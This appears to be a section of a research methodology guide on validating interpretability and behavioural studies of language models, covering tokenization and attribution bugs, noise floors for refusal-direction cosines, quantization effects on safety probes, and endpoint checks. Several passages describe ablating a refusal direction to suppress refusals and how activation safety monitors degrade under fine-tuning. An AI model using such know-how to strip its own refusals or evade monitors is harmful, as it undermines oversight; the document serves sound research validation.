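Fine-tuning studies mostly judge a model by what it writes. Mechanistic studies examine the computation that produces the text, so they need the model's weights and special software to read them. A fault can occur in the copy of the model they run or in the instrument, which is the code that turns the model's internal values into a result.

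### What these studies measure

For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 of these numbers, called activations, per token at each layer.

Researchers often look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) find a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

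Other studies train probes, like the hallucination detectors described earlier. A probe's success shows that the activations contain some information, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers remove a direction (ablation), add one (steering), or replace activations with those from another prompt (patching), and see whether the output changes.

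Any reader can spot gibberish, but a cosine of 0.4 looks the same whether or not the setup works, because the formulas accept any numbers of the right shape. Some faults are visible in the numbers, such as the invalid values that Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found in Gemma 3 1B's base model from about layer 12 onwards at 16-bit precision. Most of the faults below produced ordinary-looking numbers.

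### Reading a model through other software

Model developers name and arrange their layers differently, so analysis code written for one model often fails on another. TransformerLens, a popular analysis library, long solved this by rewriting each architecture in a common form. Dumas (2025) warns in *nnterp* that such rewrites can introduce numerical mismatches with the original model.

The nnterp library runs Hugging Face's own model code and only standardizes the names of its parts, so the same line of analysis code works on GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. It builds on NNsight, a tool for reading and changing a model's internal values as it runs.

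Using the original code also carries a risk, because that code can change. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers returned a plain array of activations instead of a tuple (an ordered list) with that array as its first item. Much analysis code takes the first item of whatever the layer returns. With a plain array, that item is the activations for the first prompt in the batch, so a study could drop all prompts after the first without raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

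These tests run whenever nnterp loads a model.

| Test | Example of a fault it can catch |
|---|---|
| Layer outputs have the expected shape | Code that reads the wrong part of the model or only one prompt |
| Attention probabilities sum to 1 for each token | Code that reads scores before their conversion to probabilities |
| Changing an internal value changes the output | An edit to a copy of the values that the model never uses |
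| Skipping layers preserves causality | An edit at the wrong point in the computation |

nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds a check that every part has received its standard name. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, with no guarantee of correctness. None of them compares the model's answers with a trusted copy's, so a model with a wrong chat template or badly quantized weights could pass them all.

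A rewritten model can also match the original closely. Jeong extracted 21 emotion directions from Llama 3.2 3B with both TransformerLens and the Hugging Face code, and the average cosine between the two sets was 0.999998. The comparison required matching the layers correctly, because Hugging Face's list of activations starts with the token embeddings, so the output of block 11 is item 12. Taking item 11 by mistake would give the previous block's output, which would also look reasonable.

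TransformerLens has since introduced an interface that runs the real Hugging Face model, as described in its migration guide. According to the release notes, version 3.0 also makes weight processing optional. Earlier versions rearranged some weights by default to make analysis easier. This processing is meant to leave the model's output unchanged, but it alters the intermediate activations, so a direction saved from an old version may not fit activations from a new one.

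Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks ("experts"), are more sensitive to small numerical differences. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains that a tiny error can change which expert is selected and then grow. A copy of a small Llama model matching the original is therefore weak evidence that a copy of a large mixture-of-experts model will match too.

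### A start-of-text token inserted twice

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) studied models that split a passage into separate claims for fact-checking. The passages were biographies with one year deliberately altered, and the model sometimes wrote the original year instead. Yen trained a probe on NQ-Swap, a dataset of passages that contradict what a model has learned, and tested whether it also detected these substitutions.

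In the test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the chat template inserted a start-of-text token, and Yen's code added a second when it tokenized the result. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.534 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59) on these inputs, so the low score doesn't establish that the probe fails on Mistral with correctly formatted prompts.

Both the AUROC and the choice of layer changed after the repair. Yen doesn't interpret the new result, because there was no random baseline for Mistral. The repair therefore removes the evidence that the probe fails on Mistral, but doesn't show that it works. Retraining the probe before the repair had given the same AUROC because the retrained probe received the same faulty input. Printing the first few token IDs would have revealed the problem.

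Yen's results on Qwen2.5-7B show why the baseline matters. In a test that separated claims with the original year from claims with the altered one, the probe reached 0.91 at layer 19 and 0.98 at the last layer. But random directions also scored anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and only with two of the three ways of drawing them. (That layer is also on a different scale, because Hugging Face normalizes the last item in its list.)

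The same code had a second fault, a random split that often put one member of an NQ-Swap pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Paired examples have nearly identical text and opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label. At layer 8 its accuracy was 24%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%.

### Directions found at one precision and used at another

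Researchers often find a direction in a 16-bit model and then use it on a 4-bit copy. The usual evidence that this works is a high cosine similarity between the directions calculated from the two copies. Chhabra and Khalili, for example, report 0.996 for Llama 2 7B at both 8 bits and 4 bits.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that such a number means little without knowing how much the estimate varies anyway. Suppose a researcher has n harmful and n harmless prompts, splits each set in half, and calculates a direction from each half. The expected cosine between the two directions, which Varshney calls the noise floor, is approximately

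E[cos] ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ² / d

Here d is the number of activations per token, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single activation. More prompts or better-separated groups raise the floor.

Varshney measured ρ values from 33 to 61 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, depending on the layer. At the layer with the highest ρ, with 256 prompts per group, κ is 627 and the floor is 0.994, which is how well two halves of the same data agree when run through the same model.

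Varshney then compared the 16-bit model's refusal direction with those of two simulated quantized copies, using 89 prompts per group.

| Copy | Cosine with the 16-bit direction | Cosine between halves within the copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No movement detected |
| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Direction rotated |

The 8-bit cosine can exceed the agreement between halves because both precisions were run on the same prompts, so their estimates share most of the sampling error. The 4-bit cosine was three standard deviations below the agreement within the 4-bit copy. The baseline comes from the 4-bit copy itself because rounding could make that copy's estimates noisier without changing the direction.

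A cosine of 0.9647 is an angle of about 15 degrees. The old direction captures 96% of the new one's length, so a statistically clear rotation may make little practical difference. Varshney also tested directions from the 16-bit model on the quantized copies. Removing the refusal direction greatly reduced refusals at every precision. The exact rates are unpublished because no one has checked the refusal classifier against human labels.

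Varshney's criticism of the published 0.996 is partly mistaken, because Chhabra and Khalili did report the n that Varshney says is missing. They used 128 prompts per group. With that many prompts, the floor for Llama 2 7B would be about 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how ρ scales to a larger model, and 0.996 is above both. However, the floor is easy to exceed when both copies are given the same prompts. Chhabra and Khalili also showed that removing the direction weakened refusal in the quantized copies, but they recalculated the direction for each copy, so they didn't test whether the original direction still works.

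Studies of probes mostly agree that quantization does little harm. Evan Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two models and applied them unchanged to altered copies of those models. Quantization lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by about 0.04 to 0.06, and roughly half the fine-tuned cases lost at least 0.05. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning.

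But AUROC can miss a fault because it depends only on how a probe ranks examples. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. In Varshney's simulation, such a shift kept the AUROC at 0.804 while accuracy at the original threshold fell from 74% to 55%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy, compared with only 17–37% when the signal itself had weakened. Plotting the quantized copy's scores against the original's distinguishes a shift from a weakened signal.

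Individual features may be less stable than probes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each ideally tied to one concept. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity after quantization correlated above 0.9 with its original activity on the same text. In Gemma 2 2B, 99% of features survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7 bits and 51% at 6 bits. Yet the 7-bit model predicted text better than the unquantized one.

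That improvement is suspicious because the baseline may have been faulty. The unquantized Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, of 459 on short blocks and 46 on long ones. Short blocks inflate perplexity, but even 46 looks too high for this model. The result from the much smaller Pythia model is better evidence, but for a weaker version of the claim. At 7 bits, its predictions got slightly worse while 14% of features failed the test.

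Duan also compared unquantized Pythia with itself and got a perfect match. That shows the comparison adds no error, but a faulty baseline would also match itself.

### Prompts that lost their text

Varshney's appendix describes a fault in the study's harness. In an early test, Qwen2.5-1.5B appeared to refuse 37.5% of harmless requests. Varshney first suspected that the refusal classifier was reacting to cautious wording, then read the 24 flagged answers. Of these, 23 contained an apology and a note that something was missing, such as a passage to summarize.

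The model was right, because the code had loaded only the instructions for the harmless prompts. Those prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset that stores an instruction and the text it applies to in separate fields. After the fix, the refusal rate fell to 5%.

The missing text also affected the internal measurements. Repairing the prompts lowered ρ at three early layers, from 40.9 to 34.3 in one case, and raised it at three later ones, whereas Varshney had predicted that the missing text would lower ρ at every layer. Assuming a constant bias therefore wouldn't have corrected the old figures. Both versions of the experiment gave believable values, and the problem was visible only in the text of the answers.

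### Contributions that added up to three

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six faults found during one research programme on refusal and moral concepts. One was in attribution, which measures how much each part of a model contributes to a direction.

The residual stream is the sum of contributions from the attention heads, the other blocks and the token embedding, so these contributions, as fractions of the true total, should sum to 1. For the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they summed to 3.05.

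Llama and Qwen models add each block's raw output to the stream. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 first normalize it:

norm(x)<sub>j</sub> = γ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The mean runs over all the values in x, γ<sub>j</sub> is a learned weight, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a block's raw output is (6, 2) and both weights are 1, the model adds only about (1.34, 0.45). The attribution code had skipped this step, so it credited the block with the full (6, 2).

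Applying the same scaling to each part's contribution brought the sum to 0.9999 and raised the MLP blocks' share from 23% to 38%. Dividing every result by three would have left that share at 23%, misrepresenting which parts mattered.

The code already checked that the sum was at least 0.90, but it had no upper limit, so 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson has since added an upper limit of 1.10. Testing the code only on Llama or Qwen wouldn't have exposed the fault, because those models don't need the missing step.

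### A positive control below the random baseline

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the refusal direction overlaps with moral concepts. The test used three moral directions to define a small subspace and measured how much of another direction lay inside it. The positive control, a case where there should be overlap, was a set of moral directions left out when defining the subspace.

At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, these controls scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile (0.557) for random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations. A low score for refusal at that token would therefore not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality, because the moral directions scored low there too.

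The activations at that token vary in relatively few ways. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σλ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σλ<sub>i</sub>²

Each λ is the variance along one of the main axes of the data. Ten equal variances give a PR of 10, and one dominant variance gives a PR near 1. At this token the PR was 14.7, compared with more than 40 in the text of the request. With so few effective dimensions, a typical random direction overlaps with a three-dimensional subspace by about √(3/14.7), or 0.45.

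The problem was more extreme for Qwen2.5-7B in the same kind of test. A single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so most random directions pointed largely along it, and the 95th percentile for random directions reached 0.92. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread lowers this baseline but can also erase real differences.

A low PR alone doesn't prove that the test is useless. GPT-OSS-20B had a similarly low PR at the corresponding token, but its moral controls scored 0.53, above the random baseline of 0.48. The test should be judged by comparing the controls with the baseline. All this evidence comes from one research programme, which demonstrated each fault on only one or two models and can't estimate how many faults it missed.

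### Damaged model or faulty instrument?

A positive control can fail because the copy of the model is broken or because the instrument is. Running the same token IDs through a reference implementation helps show which. If the next-token probabilities differ by more than normal rounding noise, the copy needs repair first. If they match, the instrument is the more likely cause.

| Fault | Where it is | Control that can reveal it | Check that can miss it |
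|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or quantized copy behaves differently | Model copy | Same tokens through the reference implementation | Comparing the copy with itself |
| Start-of-text token appears twice | Model input | Token IDs compared with a correct prompt's | Retraining the probe |
| Prompts lack their text | Model input | Reading the prompts and flagged answers | Reference implementation on the same prompts |
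| Attribution skips a step | Instrument | Contributions must sum to about 1 | A minimum with no maximum |
| Test can't recognise a known case | Instrument | Positive control against random directions | Matching outputs from two copies |
| Outcome is already at its limit | Experiment design | A second outcome the same change should affect | More samples |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between related prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect on refusal varied erratically in size and sign, but the same patch changed the model's moral judgments consistently, so the patching code worked. The model was already refusing 83–100% of the harmful versions, which left little room for refusal to rise.

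### Local measurements and behaviour recorded through an API

Commercial endpoints rarely return activations, so a researcher who records a behaviour through an API may download the same checkpoint and study a local 16-bit copy. If the claim is only about the weights, the local copy is enough, but the researcher should record the behaviour from that copy too. To explain what the endpoint did, the researcher needs evidence that the two copies behave alike.

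Researchers should first check whether the local copy shows the behaviour at a similar rate to the endpoint, given the same tokens and sampling settings. If an endpoint gives a false report in 40% of runs and the local copy does so in 5%, the local activations can't explain most of the endpoint's false reports. Someone who studied a sound copy of R1 to explain the gibberish recorded on Targon would probably be looking for a mechanism that the weights don't contain.

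Replaying the endpoint's text through the local copy doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how the local model processes the text, which may differ from how the endpoint produced it. When GLM-5's servers overwrote part of a cache, for example, the model used values from another conversation. A replay would calculate the correct values from the saved prompt, so it wouldn't reproduce the error.

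Probes such as those from Obeso and colleagues can still check replayed text for hallucinations. But because they also work on text from other models, a probe's success on replayed text doesn't show what happened inside the endpoint.

If the endpoint differs only in precision, Duan's results suggest that probes applied to fixed text will usually transfer. Measurements on text that each copy generates are less reliable. Jeong took emotion directions from the middle of generated stories, measured how similar the emotions were to one another at 16 bits and at 8 bits, and compared the two sets of similarities. Their correlation was 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 for Mistral 7B. The two copies of each model had probably generated different stories, so their activations came from different text.

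An endpoint that serves a fine-tuned version needs more caution, because fine-tuning moved Duan's probes much further. Duan could repair the affected probes without new labels, but only with activations from the updated model, which an API user doesn't have.

The researcher can also test the local result through the API. Suppose removing a direction locally stops the false reports, and a change to the prompt weakens that direction. The researcher can predict how far the rate of false reports should fall, then make the same change to the prompts sent to the endpoint. A fall of about that size would support the explanation, though the prompt change might also work in some other way. If the rate stays the same, the local mechanism probably doesn't drive the endpoint's behaviour.

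## A validation procedure to run before an experiment

Some faults in the earlier cases would have shown up within minutes, while others appeared only after thousands of requests, so it makes sense to run the quick checks first and the longer ones only if those pass. Kimi follows the same order when checking other companies' endpoints, starting with the API settings.

| Check | Pass condition | Catches | Can miss |
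|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the checkpoint, engine and provider | Someone else could rebuild the setup, and the file hashes match the developer's | Old templates, wrong checkpoints | Anything a host doesn't disclose |
| 2. Compare prompt tokens with the developer's | Identical token IDs for every type of conversation in the study | Missing turn markers, doubled start tokens, lost tool definitions | Text missing from both versions |
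| 3. Test the sampling settings | Output changes as each setting predicts | Ignored temperature, top-p or reasoning effort | Small departures from the requested value |
| 4. Compare token probabilities with a reference implementation | Differences no larger than those between two trusted setups | Bad weights, heavy quantization, attention errors | Faults that need load or length |
| 5. Reproduce one published score | Within sampling error, using the published settings | Scoring errors, large losses of ability | Changed refusals, rare faults |
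| 6. Run long outputs and tool use at the study's length and load | Fault rate below a limit fixed in advance | Cache faults, output caps, loops, parser errors | Faults rarer than about 3/n |
| 7. Read random transcripts | No unexplained oddities, and the reader agrees with the scores | Missing inputs, bad judges | Rare faults, fluent errors |
| 8. Rerun a subset on a second setup | The main effect stays within a margin fixed in advance | Faults specific to one setup | Faults in the checkpoint itself |

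After a repair or an upgrade, researchers should repeat checks 2 to 4, because a new engine version can handle the same template differently.

### Records, prompts and settings

A model's name doesn't identify exactly what ran. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues this about security claims, and its examples include open-weight models on third-party hosts. For a self-hosted copy, the record should include the repository commit, engine version, launch command, GPU type and a hash of every file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The template and configuration files need hashes too, because Moonshot AI repaired Kimi K2's tool calls without changing the weights. Michaelov and colleagues also advise noting where and when the model was downloaded and keeping a copy if possible. For a hosted model, the record should include the exact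 endpoint, its listed precision, the dates of use and the router settings.

The prompt check compares the tokens that the engine feeds to the model with those that the developer's code produces. Comparing printed text is less reliable, because a special token looks the same as ordinary characters that spell out its name. For this reason, vLLM recommends treating token IDs as the final authority, and notes that an API can return them. Kimi K3 has no text template to compare, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the engine has its own prompt-building code for that model in both the Python and Rust front ends. The researcher should test whichever front end the experiment will use.

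The test conversations should include every kind of content used in the study, such as system messages, tool definitions, tool results, and earlier tool calls with no text. A single question and answer would have missed one of Kimi K2's template faults. It also helps to decode a few token sequences and read them, because the two versions of the prompt will match even if the harness has dropped half of each question, as happened in one study of refusals.

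Hosted endpoints seldom show the final prompt the model receives, but they usually report the number of input tokens, which the researcher can compare with a local count. A reported count that is always higher by the same amount suggests a hidden system prompt or a different template. A count that is lower only in long conversations suggests that the input was truncated. Matching counts are weaker evidence than matching tokens, because different prompts can have the same number of tokens.

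An endpoint may accept a setting without applying it, so acceptance alone isn't a sufficient check. Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter, although the model doesn't support that setting and OpenAI's own API rejects it. OpenRouter accepted the request, and the model answered normally. Akimitsu's eight such test calls cost less than one US cent in total.

OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, a provider can receive a request with settings it doesn't support and will ignore them. Setting `require_parameters` to true excludes these providers. It presumably can't exclude a host whose software drops a setting by mistake, as Azure's did with reasoning effort, so the researcher still has to check the output.

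One way to check the temperature setting is to repeat a question that has a one-word answer. Suppose the reference copy answers "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.6 the split should be about 80 to 20, and at zero almost every answer should be "red". Ten requests will usually expose a temperature stuck at zero, and about 150 will usually distinguish 70% from 80%.

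A researcher learns much less from two greedy answers. Akimitsu sent R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero and got different working each time. The difference is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that its reasoning API ignores temperature, but other requests in a server's batch can also change greedy output.

### Comparisons with a reference

Check 4 needs a pass mark, and the best way to set one is to run the same token IDs through two trusted setups, such as the reference implementation on two types of GPU, and measure how far the probabilities differ. The copy under test should differ from the reference by no more than that. A larger difference needs an explanation before it counts against a provider, because *DiFR* found that a harmless change of template can also raise the score.

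Many endpoints don't return probabilities. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an audit that doesn't need them. The auditor asks everyday questions, limits each answer to one token, and compares the spread of answers with that of a trusted deployment, such as the developer's API. The audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens, and it can reuse the answers from the temperature test. But one-token answers can't reveal a fault that begins 5,000 tokens into a response.

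Model equality testing uses longer samples. It is the only method for verifying a service in *From Models to Services* (2026) that a customer can run without the provider's cooperation. The methods that need it include cryptographic proofs of the computation and hashes of the model's activations.

For check 5, published scores are most useful when they come with the prompt, sampling settings and token limit. Kimi gives the sampling settings and token limit beside its reference scores, which makes them good targets. The number of attempts matters as much as the settings. Kimi's 98.4 on AIME 2025 is an average over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 960 answers. If the attempts are independent, the standard error is about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for a single attempt at each problem. Over 960 answers, an endpoint whose true score is 95 would get about 912 right, clearly fewer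 than the official API's 945. In a single pass, it would get 28 or 29 out of 30, too close to the official API's 29 or 30 to tell them apart.

If a model scores far below its published result, the harness should be the first suspect, because the answer format and extraction rule take minutes to check and have caused large gaps before. A matching score is good evidence that the harness works and that the model hasn't lost much ability on that kind of task. It is weak evidence about anything else, including whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which some quantized copies stopped doing.

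### Long runs and transcripts

Check 6 is a small version of the experiment, with the same answer lengths, number of agent steps and number of simultaneous requests. The researcher can reproduce the load exactly on a self-hosted server, but most of the load on a commercial endpoint comes from other users, so the test should run at several times of day there.

Output caps are the easiest fault to find at this stage, since each response comes with a stop reason that distinguishes a finished answer from one that reached the limit. In Akimitsu's pilot, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit in three of six calls, so Akimitsu raised it to 32,000. The higher limit cost nothing for models that finished early, because providers charge for the tokens a model generates. (It does cost more if a model loops.)

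Providers also cap output length themselves. In May 2026 Akimitsu found one R1 endpoint that stopped at about 4,000 tokens and another that stopped at about 16,000, and excluded at least one provider for 12 models. OpenRouter now sends a request with a stated limit only to providers that support that length. A researcher should still check the stop reasons, since a listed cap can be wrong.

When a tool call fails, you often can't tell from the response whether the model or the parser caused the failure. NVIDIA's *troubleshooting tool calls* recommends repeating one failed request with token probabilities switched on, which makes the raw tokens visible in its Dynamo software. If those tokens contain a well-formed call, the parser is at fault. The method works only for requests that return the whole response at once, and for some models, including Kimi K2, it recovers only part of the output.

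For check 7, the reader should be given a random sample of transcripts from every condition, without being told which condition each came from. The flagged outputs are also worth reading, but separately, because they mostly help to explain a fault, whereas the random sample gives an estimate of how common it is. Reading can also correct the scoring, as when Smyth and colleagues found that some apparent reports were only messages that work was still under way.

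The last check is expensive, so it usually covers a subset. The subset should include every experimental condition, because the check tests whether the effect holds on both setups, and two setups can give different scores but the same effect. If a behaviour occurs about 30% of the time and each condition has 200 outputs on each setup, the effect on one setup has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between the two setups' effects has a margin of about 13. A rerun of this size can overturn a large finding, as the second run of R1 did, but has too few outputs to confirm a small one.

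### How many outputs to test

If each output has a probability p of containing a fault, and outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in n outputs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A tester who finds no faults in n outputs can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. If one output is faulty, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

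| Outputs tested | Upper limit with no faults | Upper limit with one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 0.06% |

*Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* reports that the GLM-5 fault produced three to five bad responses in 10,000 under simulated load. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, a tester needs about 7,500 requests if the rate is four in 10,000, 10,000 requests if it is three, and 6,000 if it is five. To confirm that a repair has brought the rate below four in 10,000, the tester needs another 7,500 requests with no fault.

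These numbers hold only if the tester recognises every fault. If a program catches only half of the bad outputs, the required number doubles to 15,000. Reading fifty transcripts by hand can't replace such a test, but it may reveal kinds of fault that the program wasn't written to find.

Independence is the weaker assumption, because calls in the same agent run often share a server, a cache and a damaged history. A common correction divides the number of calls by

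1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of calls per run and ρ measures how alike the calls in a run are, from 0 to 1. With 100 runs of 50 calls each and a ρ of 0.1, the 5,000 calls are worth only about 850 independent ones. If none has a fault, the upper limit is about 0.35%, instead of 0.06%.

In agent studies, counting runs is simpler than counting calls. Sixty full-length runs without a fault give an upper bound of 5% on the share of affected runs, however many calls each run contains. Twenty give a bound of about 14%. Shorter test runs don't support these bounds for full-length runs.

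The tolerable fault rate depends on the size of the effect under study. A fault that affects 1% of outputs in each condition can hardly produce a 12-point difference between them. The same rate could ruin a study of a behaviour that occurs once in 500 outputs, which would need thousands of clean outputs before the main run.

### During the run

The provider, the load and the software can all change during an experiment. To limit the effect of these changes, the harness interleaves the conditions. It sends every condition of a given question within a few minutes, in random order, instead of finishing the baseline before starting the treatment. OpenRouter's default routing can shift within minutes as prices, speeds and error rates change, so even two runs on the same afternoon may reach different mixtures of providers.

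Pinning a request to one endpoint on OpenRouter requires giving the endpoint's full name and setting `allow_fallbacks` to false. A company's name alone may match several endpoints. For example, "deepinfra" matches both the 8-bit and "turbo" endpoints that DeepInfra offers for Gemma 4 31B.

Akimitsu tried to pin providers, but the router couldn't match the names and returned no endpoints. Akimitsu then switched to a list of providers to avoid, reasoning that an outdated name on the list does no harm and the call still goes through. This makes it easier to finish a large run but harder to control what the model runs on, because calls can reach an unwanted provider without warning if its name is outdated, whereas a failed pin stops the experiment.

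Either way, the log has to show what happened. For each call it should contain:

- the time, the condition and the exact request
- the provider and endpoint that answered, with the router's identifier for the response
- the raw response, before any parsing
- the stop reason and the counts of input, output and reasoning tokens
- every failed attempt and retry

Smyth and colleagues compared the provider tags from all 200 of their pinned runs with the provider they had requested, and every one matched. This check takes a few lines of code, and without it an experimenter can't know whether the router followed the pin.

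Researchers can detect a change in the endpoint by sending a small fixed set of prompts at the start of the run and at regular intervals afterwards. They compare each batch of outputs with the earlier ones, using the same tests as for a reference copy. *From Models to Services* notes that statistical auditing of closed models is limited to such comparisons with past samples. These comparisons can't show which version was right. If the batches differ, researchers should analyse the data from before and after the change separately.

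### Exclusions and reporting

Researchers should write the exclusion rules before they see any results, and base them on signs of technical failure, such as an error code, an empty answer, a stop at the token limit or a response from the wrong provider. A rule such as "exclude incoherent answers" needs a threshold and a fixed judge. It also needs more caution, because the treatment may cause the incoherence, as it can in fine-tuning studies.

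Retrying failed calls can bias the results. Akimitsu retried each cut-off answer up to twice, then recorded it as missing. Suppose half of a model's answers to hard questions exceed the length limit. The short answers are right 80% of the time, and the long ones would be right 50% of the time if finished, so the true score is 65%. After two retries, 87.5% of the questions have a finished answer, but all of these answers are short, so their score is 80%. Raising the limit solves this problem, while adding retries makes it harder to notice. Retrying after network errors is much safer, provided the errors are unrelated to answer length.

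The researcher should report the results in at least two ways, once without the excluded outputs and once counting them as failures. When comparing two conditions, the researcher can also easily calculate the most that the missing outputs could matter, by assuming first that every missing answer would have favoured the effect and then that every one would have gone against it. The width of the resulting range equals the sum of the shares of outputs missing from the two conditions.

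When only a few answers are missing, they can change the measured effect only slightly. In Akimitsu's data, 103 of the 22,800 answers planned for each condition were missing without the irrelevant passage, and 95 were missing with it. Whatever those answers would have been, the drop in accuracy lies between about 11.9 and 12.7 points. Akimitsu also reports a drop of 12.8 points, instead of 12.3, when the two problems with the most cut-off answers are excluded. If 2% of the answers without the passage and 10% of those with it had been missing, the drop could have been anywhere from about 6 to 18 points.

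Smyth and colleagues took a similar precaution with the eight runs they repeated. No pooled result changed by more than half a point when they included the repeats instead of leaving those runs out.

Michaelov and colleagues offer a checklist for the written report. The first question is whether the paper makes any claim that should hold beyond the outputs it describes. A paper needs little evidence of stability if it shows only that a system once behaved in a certain way, but if it attributes a trait to a model, it has to identify the system precisely enough for a reader to run the same version.

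### Own hardware, a pinned provider or the deployed endpoint

Researchers disagree about which copy of a model to study. Michaelov and colleagues favour a fixed version that the researcher runs, because its behaviour can't change between experiments and other people can test it later. The researcher can also access all of its token probabilities and internal values. Researchers can rent the hardware, as long as they control the software.

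The usual objection to running a model on rented GPUs is the cost, which may be lower than many people assume. An estimate posted in the discussion after the July 2026 appeal to pin providers put gpt-oss-120b on a rented GPU at $0.14 to $0.46 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 to $0.19 through OpenRouter. At those prices, a study with 50 million output tokens would cost $7 to $23 instead of $5 to $9.50. For DeepSeek R1, which needs eight large GPUs, the estimate was about $3 per million, compared with $2.50. A language model produced these figures, and the researcher who posted them thought they were a little optimistic. They also apply only to large batches that keep the GPUs busy, so someone who pauses to adjust prompts will pay for a lot of idle time.

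The more serious drawback of self-hosting is that it requires expertise. A researcher who hosts a model takes over the provider's job and can make the same mistakes, although control over the setup makes it possible to find and repair them. The copy of Kimi K2 that lost most of its tool calls was self-hosted, and the engineer who repaired it had help from both Moonshot AI and the vLLM team.

A pinned provider avoids this work and makes it practical to run very large models and many requests in parallel. The appeal's author accepted it for that reason, but still regarded controlled hardware as the only safe option. The provider can change or withdraw the setup without notice, as happened with the R1 endpoint on Targon. Using two pinned providers, as Smyth and colleagues did for two of their models, gives some idea of how much the choice of provider affects the results. The pooled figure then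 describes a fixed mixture of providers, as they acknowledge.

Akimitsu deliberately studied models through the router, reasoning that people who apply them will access them this way. Akimitsu also wanted consistency, since closed models are available only as services and running the open ones locally would have added a difference between the two groups unrelated to the weights. Michaelov and colleagues agree that research on how AI affects people should generally use the systems available to people, if the paper justifies the choice.

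The argument from real use is sound for questions about users, but it is harder to apply than it looks, because a router's customers don't all get the same service and the mix of endpoints changes by the minute. Akimitsu also removed providers with low output caps, which an ordinary customer might not do, so the study measured slightly better service than the default. A claim about what users get would need a sample of endpoints weighted by traffic.

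Whether the consistency argument holds depends on the conclusion being drawn. Akimitsu found similar accuracy for open models (53.0%) and closed ones (51.7%). This is a fair comparison of services, but it may understate the accuracy of the open models themselves, since third parties served many of them, sometimes at reduced precision, while closed models usually run on software that their developers control or approve.

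To support a claim about a model's weights, researchers need to run at least the final experiment on hardware they control. If the model is too large for that, a pinned provider is a reasonable substitute when checks 4 and 8 pass. For a claim about what users receive, researchers need to test the deployed endpoints and report the dates. Much of the disagreement comes from papers that collect data in one of these ways but draw a conclusion that requires another.

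### Matching the checks to the study

Few projects need all eight checks at full strength.

| | Small behavioural study | Agent evaluation | Interpretability study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to run it | Own or rented GPU if the model fits, otherwise a pinned endpoint | Pinned endpoint, with a subset elsewhere | Own hardware, or a research service that exposes activations |
| Checks to run in full | 2, 3 and 7 | 2, 3, 6 and 8 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 |
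| Check to shorten | 6, if the answers are short | 5, if no published score uses tools | 6, if the analysis uses fixed text |
| Reasonable minimum | 300 outputs searched by program, 50 read | 60 full-length runs | A few thousand tokens compared |

In a behavioural study that asks one model 1,000 short questions under two conditions, problems are most likely in the template, the settings and the scoring, which are all easy to check. The 300 test outputs can come from a pilot that the project needs anyway. If the behaviour is rare or concerns safety, a benchmark score is almost no evidence about it, so the researcher should put the effort into rerunning the study's own questions on a second setup.

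In an agent evaluation, small faults accumulate and the harness handles more of each run. The 60 runs may cost as much as one condition of the experiment. They can count towards the final data if the researcher decided beforehand to keep them and changes nothing afterwards. A team that can afford only 20 runs should state that faults could affect up to 14% of its runs. For false reports and other behaviour that depends on what the agent has seen, the exact requests in the log matter more than any score.

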